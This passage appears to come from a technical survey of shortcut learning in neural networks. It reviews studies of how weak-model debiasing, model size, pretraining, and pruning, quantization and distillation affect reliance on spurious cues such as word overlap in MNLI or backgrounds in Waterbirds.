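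The best size for the weak model also depends on the cue. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) combined a BERT-base main model with weak models of different sizes. The table gives the main model's accuracy on examples where each cue misleads. The simplest weak model was a logistic regression for the MNLI cues and a small multilayer network for the FEVER cues.

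| Weak model | MNLI: all words overlap | MNLI: second sentence copied from first | MNLI: negation | FEVER: claim alone | FEVER: evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 14.4% | 77.2% | 82.5% | 88.1% |
| Simplest | 38.9% | 26.5% | **77.7%** | 87.8% | 94.2% |
| BERT-tiny | **45.3%** | 29.5% | 77.1% | 86.9% | **96.0%** |
| BERT-mini | 43.0% | **33.8%** | 75.2% | 86.8% | 95.0% |
| BERT-small | 40.7% | 30.7% | 73.3% | 87.7% | 94.4% |
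| BERT-medium | 36.8% | 27.1% | 72.4% | 87.2% | 94.4% |
| BERT-base | 37.8% | 29.9% | 60.8% | **89.8%** | 93.9% |

The negation column has the clearest trend. Spotting the word "not" takes hardly any capacity, and every weak model larger than the tiny BERT made the main model perform worse than it did without a weak model. For the claim-only cue, the best weak model was as large as the main one. Many of the other differences are within the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues trained each weak model only on examples that contain the cue, which probably explains why using BERT-base as the weak model did not cause the collapse that Sanh and colleagues saw with a smaller one.

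Pretraining matters as well as size. Clark and colleagues got no benefit from using the lower layers of BERT as the weak model, and switched to a small network without pretraining. *Think Twice* (2023) reports that, for question answering, a BERT-base trained from scratch was the weak model that best separated examples with the cue from those without it.

How well these methods work also depends on how difficult the task is. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021), Dagaev, Roads and colleagues used a network with one small convolutional layer to find a red or blue line that they had added to 30% of the training images. They tested all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The benefit was smaller for pairs that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, possibly because the small network could learn the objects themselves.

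### Mistakes that have nothing to do with a shortcut

A weak model can get an example wrong because the example is difficult or mislabelled. Sanh and colleagues found that the examples their weak model got confidently wrong were mostly of a kind that is often mislabelled. A product of experts gives these examples the largest gradients, but it treats examples normally when the weak model is merely unsure. Dagaev and colleagues instead weighted each image by the probability that the small network assigned to the wrong label, so their large network trained mostly on images the small one had failed to learn, whatever the reason.

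*Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training* (Korakakis and Vlachos, 2023) cites earlier evidence that common weak models often lead to the opposite mistake, discarding useful examples because they are easy. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) instead uses disagreement among pruned copies of a network as a sign of difficulty.

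A weak model also cannot distinguish a simple spurious feature from a simple legitimate one. Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026), in *Fairness is Not Flat*, trained a linear model to predict income from census data and removed any feature with more than twice the average weight. This method flagged capital gains as a shortcut. But capital gains are a form of income, so a large weight on them is not evidence of a spurious correlation.

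### Full-size networks as shortcut finders

A large network can also find the shortcut if its training stops early enough. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) describes training a full-size BERT briefly on a few thousand examples and using it as the weak model. When the weak model was trained on 2,000 examples, the main model scored 80.7% on MNLI and 55.2% on the HANS sentences that break the rule. Sanh and colleagues got 81.4% and 56.4% with the 4-million-parameter model, so using a small dataset worked almost as well as using a small network.

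Just Train Twice, a method for both images and text, trains a network briefly and then trains again with extra weight on the examples it got wrong. In a comparison in *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024), it raised accuracy on a group of misleading CelebA photographs from 47.0% to 76.8%, but added only about one point on a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) also uses a full-size network, trained for one pass through the data, to guess which CelebA images contain the cue. These guesses were enough to find parts of an ordinary network that did better than the whole network on an unbiased test.

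Dagaev and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. The weights from their small network predicted whether an image had the added line with 91.5% accuracy. Those from a full-size network reached 70.0%, the same as always answering that there is no line. However, the researchers trained the full-size network for up to 150 epochs, and by then it could classify most images correctly whether or not they had the line. Their comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of size from that of long training.

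Recent methods often combine several restrictions. The weak model in *DBR* (2025) has a single hidden layer of 100 units and trains for one epoch on only part of the data. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) notes that the final result depends strongly on how thoroughly the auxiliary model captures the bias. Using a small model is one way to capture it, but large networks trained briefly have also succeeded.

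Sometimes the larger network learns the cue. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network together in a product of experts, without the extra loss that Clark and colleagues put on the weak network. They used images of digits whose colour matched the label 99% of the time. On digits with a misleading colour, the five-layer network scored 1.9% and the three-layer network 83.2%. The shallow network learned the core feature whether it had more or fewer parameters than the deep one, so depth mattered more than total size. When the two networks had equal depth, which network learned the colour varied from run to run.

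The smaller network can also rely less on the shortcut when the networks are trained separately. Dagaev and colleagues trained a linear classifier and the 56-layer ResNet-56 on coloured digits. When they removed the colour, the linear classifier scored 61.7% and ResNet-56 only 38.4%, although ResNet-56 recognised digits better when both had trained without colour. A linear classifier can already learn much of the shape of a digit, so the task did not exceed its capacity the way MNLI exceeded the capacity of the 4-million-parameter BERT.

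The assumption therefore holds when the small network can learn the cue but not the core feature. It doesn't imply that reliance on shortcuts falls steadily as networks grow. In image experiments, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that networks exaggerated a bias in their training data least at intermediate capacity, and more at lower or higher capacity.

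## Large networks can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions

A large enough network can sort Waterbirds pictures by background and memorise the 56 waterbirds on land, an option that a small network doesn't have. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of networks and found that this option made large ones worse under one kind of training.

### Worst-group error at different sizes

The experiments used two image tasks. On CelebA, the network had to tell whether a celebrity had blond hair, and the spurious feature was gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show a blond man. The researchers trained ResNet10, a ten-layer image network, at widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed each picture through a fixed ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomly combined its outputs into between 1 and 10,000 new features and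 trained only a final layer on those features. More random features give the final layer more ways to fit individual pictures.

The main experiments used a reweighted loss, which gives every group the same total weight:

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\ell_i(w)}{p_{g(i)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $p_{g(i)}$ is the share of the training set that belongs to that example's group. Pictures of waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so each gets a weight of about 86, and together they count for a quarter of the loss, compared with 1.2% in ordinary training. The table gives the error on the worst group of test pictures.

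| Training | Network | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | Best small network | 25.6% (width 1) | 26.6% (90 features) |
| Reweighted | Large enough for zero training error | over 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Ordinary | Any size | over 50% | about 44% |

With reweighting, the best small networks misclassified 12.4% of training pictures in the worst CelebA group and 17.7% in the worst Waterbirds group, and they did only moderately worse on new pictures. The largest CelebA networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly but misclassified more than 60% of blond men in new pictures. Average test error fell as the networks grew, so anyone choosing a network by average test error would have picked one of the worst for blond men.

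Even the narrowest ResNet10 classified about three quarters of its worst group correctly, so it could evidently recognise blond hair. The results therefore concern networks that can use the core feature. They don't contradict the three-bit example, because the smallest network there could not represent the rule.

### Which rule leaves fewer examples to memorise

A large network can reach zero training error with either rule by memorising the examples that rule gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues proposed that training favours the rule that requires less memorising, and built a synthetic dataset to test this.

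The dataset has 3,000 points. The spurious feature disagrees with the label in 10% of them, called the minority. Each point has 100 core numbers, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise with a variance of 100, and 100 spurious numbers, each equal to the spurious feature (+1 or −1) plus noise with a variance of 1. A single core number predicts the label barely better than chance, but averaging all 100 reduces the noise variance to 1. The average has the wrong sign when the noise is more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens 15.9% of the time, so the core rule, which predicts the label from the sign of this average, gets about 476 points wrong. The spurious rule does the same with the spurious numbers. Their average has a noise variance of 0.01 and its sign practically always matches the spurious feature, so this rule gets only the 300 minority points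 wrong.

| Training set | Left to memorise under the spurious rule | Left to memorise under the core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 points, 10% minority | 300 | 476 |
| 3,000 points, half minority | 1,500 | 476 |
| 600 points, half minority | 300 | 95 |

Using the shortcut requires less memorisation than using the other feature in the original dataset, but more when the groups are balanced. This count is rough because it treats the choice as all or nothing, whereas a real classifier can mix the two features, and because it ignores points that a rule classifies correctly by only a small margin. The exact crossover, at a minority share of 15.9%, is therefore unreliable.

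The simulations match the count on the direction of the effect. With a 10% minority, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, against 28.5% for the best small model. With balanced groups, large models beat all the small ones. When the researchers replaced the spurious signal with pure noise, increasing model size also no longer did harm. A noisier cue weakened the effect too, as expected, since a rule based on it would leave more to memorise.

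To prove a version of the claim, Sagawa and colleagues used a linear model whose inputs are one core number, one spurious number and $N$ numbers of pure noise. When the model can separate the training data perfectly, training the logistic loss without a penalty leads to the classifier with the smallest weights that gets every point right by a fixed margin:

$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y^{(i)}\,(w\cdot x^{(i)})\ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

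If $N$ is large, each point's noise is nearly at right angles to every other point's. A weight placed along one point's noise changes the answer for that point and hardly any other, which amounts to memorising it, and every memorised point adds to $\lVert w\rVert^2$. The spurious rule has to memorise only the minority and the core rule a fixed fraction of everything:

$$\lVert w_{\text{spurious}}\rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

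In these bounds, $n$ is the number of points, $n_{\min}$ the number in the minority, $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ the typical squared length of a point's noise, and the $\gamma$s are constants. In the proof, a weight of 1.3125 on the spurious feature fits the whole majority and adds 1.7 to the total, however many points there are. Each exception adds about $6.8/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$.

According to the theorem, the worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough noise inputs, whereas a reweighted model with no noise inputs can keep it below a quarter. The proof requires the minority group to make up at most one in 2,001 data points. This is a far greater imbalance than in the simulated data, so the simulations are the better guide to ordinary cases.

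The minimisation also explains why reweighting fails for large models, since the group weights $1/p_{g(i)}$ do not appear in it. Once a model can fit every point, multiplying the loss on some points by 86 does not change the classifier that training eventually reaches.

### Discarding data and discouraging memorisation

Discarding majority examples does change that classifier. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training pictures and 4.6% of Waterbirds. In the synthetic example, this gives the last row of the table above, where the core rule is much less demanding. A large network trained on the reduced CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small reweighted network trained on all the data. On the reduced datasets, larger networks did better both on the worst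 group and on average, so size was harmful only when the groups were imbalanced.

A preference for memorising fewer examples can't fully explain why models keep the shortcut. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, studied a case in which the core feature fully determines the label but has a weaker signal than a cue that is right 90% of the time. A model using the core feature would have no exceptions to memorise, but theirs still learned the cue first. When the inputs contained no noise specific to each example, the remaining errors made the model switch to the core feature, and it classified new exceptions correctly. When the inputs did contain such noise, the model used it to memorise the exceptions. The training loss then fell to zero, leaving no errors to make the model switch.

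They proved both outcomes for a linear model with a large training set. The experiment varies the noise in the data and barely changes the number of parameters, so it is evidence about memorising in general and only indirect evidence about the effect of model size. But it suggests that both the strength of the cue and the number of exceptions matter.

Bayat and colleagues also tried to remove the incentive to memorise. They trained two auxiliary networks on random halves of the data and had each predict the half it had not seen, where memorised answers don't help. The main network was then trained on the sum of its own logits and the logarithm of those predictions, after a calibration step. Sanh and colleagues used the same product form with a small weak model. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. The method changes the loss but not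 the size of the main network, so a network with room to memorise doesn't have to rely on the cue.

### Larger networks under ordinary training

A year after the width experiments, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They trained three families of image networks and the language model BERT at different depths or widths. Some were pretrained on a large general dataset, and others started from random weights. The tasks were Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks, and MNLI with negation as the cue.

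Larger networks did no worse on the worst group in any of these settings. Among pretrained networks, worst-group error fell as size increased on Waterbirds and MNLI. On Waterbirds, it was about 18% lower for the 152-layer ResNet than for the 18-layer one. Size made no clear difference on CelebA or for networks that started from random weights.

The studies disagree mainly because they trained with different losses. Pham and colleagues used ordinary training, as is normal when nobody has labelled the groups. Getting every waterbird on land wrong then adds very little to a small network's training loss, so the network uses the background and leaves those errors in place. A large network also uses the background, but memorises the exceptions in the training set. Both networks misclassify new waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues had seen the same thing in their ordinary runs, as the last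 row of the first table shows. When Pham and colleagues repeated Sagawa and colleagues' set-up without reweighting, the largest models again got about half of the worst group wrong on Waterbirds and on blond hair.

The starting error matters for the same reason. With reweighting, the small CelebA network did fairly well on blond men, and the large ones did worse. Under ordinary training, even the small network did not do well on them. Nearly all the networks in the main comparison were also large enough to fit almost the whole training set. The flat curves therefore mostly compare large networks with larger ones, and show little about what happens when networks first become large enough to memorise.

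The two studies also enlarged different parts of the network. The earlier Waterbirds experiment kept the pretrained part at 18 layers and enlarged the final stage, which could memorise, to 10,000 features. Pham and colleagues enlarged the pretrained part, and a larger pretrained network probably starts with better features for recognising a bird's shape. This fits their finding that size helped only when the networks were pretrained.

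They advise using larger pretrained models when group labels are missing. This is sensible, but group labels help more than a larger model when they are available. In their tests, ordinary training reached 39.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, less than half of what had been achieved by minimising the worst group's loss, which uses those labels.

### Why extra width may change nothing

Theory gives a reason to expect flat curves under ordinary training. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measure reliance by replacing the core part of an input with an unrelated one and checking whether the model's output still follows the original label:

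$$C=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f([\tilde x,\,y]),\; g\big)$$

Here $y$ is the spurious part, $g$ is the original label and $\tilde x$ is the replacement. If a truck replaces a boat in front of blue water and the output still leans towards "boat", $C$ is positive.

In Bombari and Mondelli's linear model, the core part alone determines the label, apart from noise. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, linear regression separates the core part from the cue, and $C$, which measures reliance on the cue, is zero on average. A penalty makes $C$ positive because sharing the weight between two correlated features keeps the penalty smaller. A very strong penalty brings $C$ back towards zero by shrinking every output. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, given enough data, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where a stronger penalty increases reliance. Tuning the penalty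 on ordinary test data therefore leaves some reliance on the cue.

They then analysed random-features models, the kind of model in the Waterbirds size experiment, in which only the last layer learns. When the number of random features $p$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, the model makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n}+\frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

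where $2d$ is the number of inputs, $\lambda$ is the penalty actually applied, and $\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. Without any applied penalty, the first term remains and the model still relies on the cue. The width $p$ then drops out of the formula, so widening an already very wide model makes no difference.

The choice of activation function can matter more than width. In a simulation with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, a tanh activation gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the cue, while a nearly linear activation gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance. A two-layer ReLU network with 300 hidden units, trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, also kept relying on the cue with hardly any penalty. The theory assumes a squared loss and a model width much larger than the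 number of training examples, so it does not apply to networks that are too small to memorise.

A penalty on the weights had the opposite effect in some of the earlier experiments. When Sagawa and colleagues raised it from 0.0001 to 0.1 for large reweighted CelebA networks, worst-group error fell. The networks could no longer fit every exception, and reweighting made the remaining mistakes count more in the loss. Under ordinary training, a stronger penalty again brought no benefit. Even with the strong penalty and reweighting, the best CelebA result came from a small network, though on Waterbirds larger models seemed to do better.

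### Larger image networks can pick up different cues

A single average can hide what happens to individual cues as networks grow. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), looked for shortcuts in the spatial frequencies of photographs. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine texture. For each class, the researchers removed one frequency at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose. They then kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most and filtered the rest out of every test picture.

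If a network still recognises most filtered zebras, it can identify them from those frequencies alone. If it also labels many other filtered pictures as zebras, it is probably using those frequencies to detect zebras regardless of what else the picture contains. The table gives both rates for two networks trained on ten ImageNet classes.

| Class | ResNet18: recognised | ResNet18: other pictures given this label | ResNet50: recognised | ResNet50: other pictures given this label |
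|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 80% | 11.8% | 16% | 4.9% |
| Airliner | 8% | 0.4% | 54% | 22.0% |
| Container ship | 54% | 18.9% | 70% | 22.9% |

The larger network, ResNet50, mostly lost the shortcut for zebras, gained one for airliners and kept one for container ships. Two networks with other architectures, VGG16 and the transformer ViT-B, also had a shortcut for container ships. Wang and colleagues tested the two ResNets on artworks, toys and sculptures of horses, which share a zebra's shape but not its stripes. ResNet18 classified 3% of them as zebras and ResNet50 classified 6%, so neither network had learned much about the shape.

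These results show that more capacity does not reliably remove this kind of shortcut. They are weak evidence about the average effect of size, because the larger network, ResNet50, was also less accurate than ResNet18 on the ordinary test pictures (86.2% against 92.0%).

### How pretraining makes use of a few exceptions

A network can ignore exceptions, memorise them, or learn something from them that it applies to new cases. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretraining makes the last of these more likely. They compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. The large version of BERT has 340 million parameters, about three times as many as the base version.

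The table gives accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples and on HANS, where a model that always applied the word-overlap rule would score 50%. The last column shows how accurately models trained to spot paraphrases classify PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that contain the same words but often differ in meaning.

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random start | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
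| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

On HANS, pretraining raised the score of the same network by 12.6 points. Moving from the base to the large version added 8.9 points for BERT but only 3.0 for RoBERTa. At the base size, pretraining on ten times as much text added 11.6 points. A small model pretrained on more text scored higher than a model three times its size pretrained on less text.

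The improvement depended on the exceptions in the training data. Tu and colleagues counted 727 MNLI examples in which every word of the second sentence occurs in the first but the first does not imply it. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably by a narrower criterion.) When the researchers removed examples of this kind, starting with those that had the most overlap, accuracy on HANS fell. After they removed 6.4%, most pretrained models were close to chance, like the model without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not lower accuracy. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others, but it also needed the exceptions.

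There is good evidence that the models did more than memorise these examples. During training, BERT-base's accuracy on exceptions it had not seen kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data, although its average accuracy had levelled off by the fifth. Stopping after the usual three or four passes would have been too soon. An earlier BERT-base model scored 53.8% on HANS, nearly nine points below the one trained for longer.

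Pretraining helped much less on PAWS. The training data for that task contain only 247 pairs with the same words and different meanings, and neither model size nor pretraining text brought a consistent gain. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on such pairs, accuracy was still only around 90% after nearly 12,000 examples, whereas the same number of HANS examples quickly brought the models to 100%. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9 words, while PAWS sentences average 21 and have more complicated grammar. A few hundred exceptions can therefore be enough when the distinction is simple, as in HANS, but far too few when it is as subtle as in PAWS.

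Pretraining may also affect whether a network learns the core rule or memorises exceptions to the shortcut. A network that already has good features for grammar or bird shape makes fewer mistakes when it uses the core rule, so it has fewer examples left to memorise. This would explain why larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds even though they had more room to memorise, but none of these studies measured this effect directly.

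### Size and data in vision-language models

Large models that match images with text give a broader test of pretraining. They can classify an image without further training by choosing the label whose description matches it best. They therefore cannot memorise the exceptions in a task's training set, and any reliance on a cue comes from pretraining. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 such models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*.

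They used ImageNet for general accuracy, CelebA for a single cue, and UrbanCars for two cues at once. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object may be misleading, such as a cow beside a city car. The table shows rank correlations between model size and accuracy. A value of 1 means the models have the same order by size as by accuracy, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

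| | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Models with more parameters tended to have better general accuracy, but parameter count had almost no relation to accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both agreed with the car, and 0.16 when both were misleading. Larger models were therefore no worse on the hardest pictures, but they improved much less there than on the easy ones. The correlation between the amount of data and accuracy was at least 0.5 for every kind of picture.

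Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differ only in size. On average, the larger models scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, 0.6 lower on the worst CelebA group and 4.2 lower on the worst UrbanCars group. The UrbanCars drop is weak evidence that size hurts, because the 26 comparisons are all the possible pairs within 11 sets of models, so they overlap, and results vary widely within a set. In one set, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% as the models grew. The average drop also comes entirely from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 families. Among the other 17 pairs, the larger model was about 1.5 points better on average. Size therefore seems to have no dependable effect on this test.

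The quality of the data may matter as much as the amount. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered set of about 2 billion captioned images, averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, while those trained on a similar amount of unfiltered web data averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues credit the whole gap to filtering, but the two groups of models also differ in architecture, so the true effect could be smaller. There is also some evidence that fine-tuning can reduce reliance on spurious cues after pretraining. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns that affect large vision-language models, and fine-tuning on synthetic examples of some patterns improved accuracy on others the models had not seen.

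More pretraining data does not always help, because the data can contain cues of their own. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the barely visible traces that cameras and image compression leave in pictures. Some kinds of object appear more often with certain compression settings, so the traces help predict the label. This link is stronger in ImageNet-21k than in the smaller ImageNet-1k (0.067 against 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the traces more easily misled networks pretrained on the larger dataset.

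To check that the link was the cause, Stojnić and colleagues gave each ImageNet-1k class its own compression setting and varied how often pictures in the class used it. As the link got stronger, a ResNet50 did better on test pictures compressed in the same way and worse on the originals, though its size stayed the same. Changing the colours of training pictures, blurring them and turning some grey made the network much less sensitive to the compression traces.

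## What pruning, quantization and distillation discard

A large network may have learned the core feature, the shortcut and memorised exceptions before it is compressed. Compression can remove any of these, and each technique tends to remove different ones.

Magnitude pruning, the common version, deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values and trains the rest further to recover accuracy. Structured pruning deletes whole units, such as attention heads. Both methods keep the weights that matter most on average, so they tend to delete weights that matter for only a few inputs.

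Quantization rounds each weight to one of a fixed set of values, 256 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the values are evenly spaced, rounding shifts a weight by at most 0.004 at 8 bits, but by up to 0.067 at 4 bits. A shift of 0.067 makes little difference to a weight of 0.8 but can wipe out a weight of 0.05, so quantization tends to erase weak signals and keep strong ones.

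Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. The usual loss is

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{teacher}},$$

where the first term compares the student's answer with the correct label, the second compares it with the teacher's probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The student learns about the teacher only through its outputs on the examples used. If a cue and the core feature agree on nearly all of those, the student can match the teacher closely by using the cue.

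### Rare images and classes

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned image networks gradually during training and quantized others after training. They trained 30 networks for each setting to separate the effect of compression from the variation between runs. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than average accuracy did.

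| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 |

At a 5% significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would count as affected by chance alone, so the mildest settings had very little effect. Pruning half the weights lowered average accuracy by less than one point but affected many more classes. Fewer classes lost accuracy than gained it, but the losses were larger.

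Hooker and colleagues then looked for individual images that most pruned networks labeled differently from most unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these made up 10% of the ImageNet test images and 16% of CelebA. They were already difficult for an unpruned network, which got only about 40% of the ImageNet ones right. In a study with 85 people, 44% of such images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other images. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of the others, so some of what pruning removed was probably not worth keeping.

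Pruned networks were also less accurate on altered images. At 90% pruning, accuracy was lower than the unpruned network's by 40%, in relative terms, on images with speckled noise and by 8% on images with changed brightness.

None of these tests contains a known shortcut, but they suggest how pruning could increase reliance on one, because the exceptions to a shortcut are rare examples too. A network that forgets what it learned from the 56 waterbirds on land still has the background rule. Unlike training a small network with reweighting, deleting memorised exceptions from a trained network doesn't give it a better rule.

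### BERT with fewer weights

Du and colleagues tested shortcuts directly. They compressed BERT-base and compared accuracy on ordinary test data with accuracy on data where a cue misleads. For MNLI, the misleading data were the HANS sentences. For FEVER, they were two rebalanced sets of claims, and for QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same, they were the PAWS sentence pairs. The researchers first computed the share of a model's ordinary accuracy that it loses on the misleading data, then divided the compressed model's share by BERT-base's:

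$$\Delta=\frac{A_{\text{ordinary}}-A_{\text{misleading}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}}},\qquad F_{\text{bias}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{compressed}}}{\Delta_{\text{BERT-base}}}$$

A value above 1 means that the compressed model loses a larger share. With 60% of the weights pruned, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.4% on MNLI and from 59.8% to 52.8% on HANS. The two shares are

$$\frac{83.4-52.8}{83.4}=0.367,\qquad \frac{84.2-59.8}{84.2}=0.290,$$

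and their ratio is 1.266.

| Weights pruned | MNLI | HANS | Relative bias, MNLI | Relative bias, FEVER | Relative bias, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 59.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 84.4% | 55.5% | 1.182 | 1.045 | 1.037 |
| 40% | 84.0% | 54.7% | 1.204 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 60% | 83.4% | 52.8% | 1.266 | 1.068 | 1.061 |
| 70% | 81.8% | 52.2% | 1.249 | 1.063 | 1.065 |

The effect is clear on MNLI and small on the other two tasks. HANS accuracy has a floor near 50%, which limits how high relative bias can rise. At an MNLI accuracy of 83.4%, a HANS accuracy of 50% would give a relative bias of only 1.38. This floor helps explain why relative bias dipped at 70% pruning even though HANS accuracy fell again.

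Pruning 60% of BERT-base's weights removed 7.0 of the 9.8 points it scored above chance (50%) on HANS, but only 0.8 of the roughly 51 points it scored above chance (33%) on MNLI. Since the pruned network still gets 83.4% on MNLI, it is unlikely to be guessing on HANS, and its score there more probably comes from the word-overlap rule.

Deleting attention heads had a similar effect. Du and colleagues removed 28 of BERT-base's 144 heads in each of three versions. MNLI accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original model's, while HANS accuracy fell to between 53.7% and 55.5%.

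They also divided the MNLI test examples into an easy set, which shortcuts can solve, and a hard set. With 40% of the weights pruned, accuracy was 91.0% on the easy examples and 74.9% on the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. At 85% pruning, the gap was 22.7 points. This fits growing reliance on shortcuts, but any weakened model would be expected to lose the most accuracy on hard examples.

The training schedule may have disadvantaged the compressed models. Every model trained for five passes through the data, but Tu and colleagues found that BERT-base kept improving on unseen exceptions until about the tenth pass. If compressed models learn from exceptions more slowly, longer training might close part of the gap.

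### Is it the size or the compression?

Du and colleagues compared two distilled models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, with two six-layer models made without distillation. One was the first six layers of BERT-base, and the other was pretrained from scratch. All four had 66 million parameters. The table also includes the pruned network closest to them in size.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Average relative bias, three tasks |
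|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 109 million parameters | 84.2% | 59.8% | 1 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3% | 51.2% | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | 83.1% | 51.4% | 1.162 |
| First six layers of BERT-base | 80.8% | 51.6% | 1.155 |
| Six layers, pretrained from scratch | 81.6% | 52.2% | 1.130 |
| BERT-base, 40% pruned | 84.0% | 54.7% | 1.101 |

Most of the distilled models' excess bias came with having six layers, since even the six-layer network pretrained from scratch showed about four fifths of it. The figures therefore support a weaker conclusion than that of Du and colleagues, who inferred from the distilled models' slightly higher bias that compression itself plays a significant role. All four six-layer models were also within about two points of the HANS floor. MiniLM's relative bias on MNLI was higher than the truncated model's (1.309 against 1.247) mainly because MiniLM did better on ordinary MNLI examples,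 since their HANS scores differed by only 0.2 points.

The pruned network did better than all four with nearly the same number of remaining parameters. It kept all twelve layers, so depth may matter as well as parameter count.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025), a larger study of distillation, shows the same measurement problem. It distilled language and image models of several sizes on MNLI, QQP, CelebA and Waterbirds, and many of the teachers had been trained with methods designed to remove shortcuts. Students generally did worse than their teachers on both ordinary and misleading data, and the smallest students tended to lose more on the misleading data. Bigger teachers did not reliably help. Under standard training, replacing a medium teacher with a base-size one widened the smallest students' gap between ordinary and misleading data from 6.5 to 8.1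 points.

Cheng and colleagues also trained models of the same sizes without a teacher. Accuracy on the misleading data, where the cue fails, was almost the same with and without distillation, usually within a point on the text tasks. Distillation in these tests mostly improved accuracy on ordinary data, where the cue works. The researchers interpreted the smaller gap without a teacher as less bias, but it came from lower accuracy on ordinary data.

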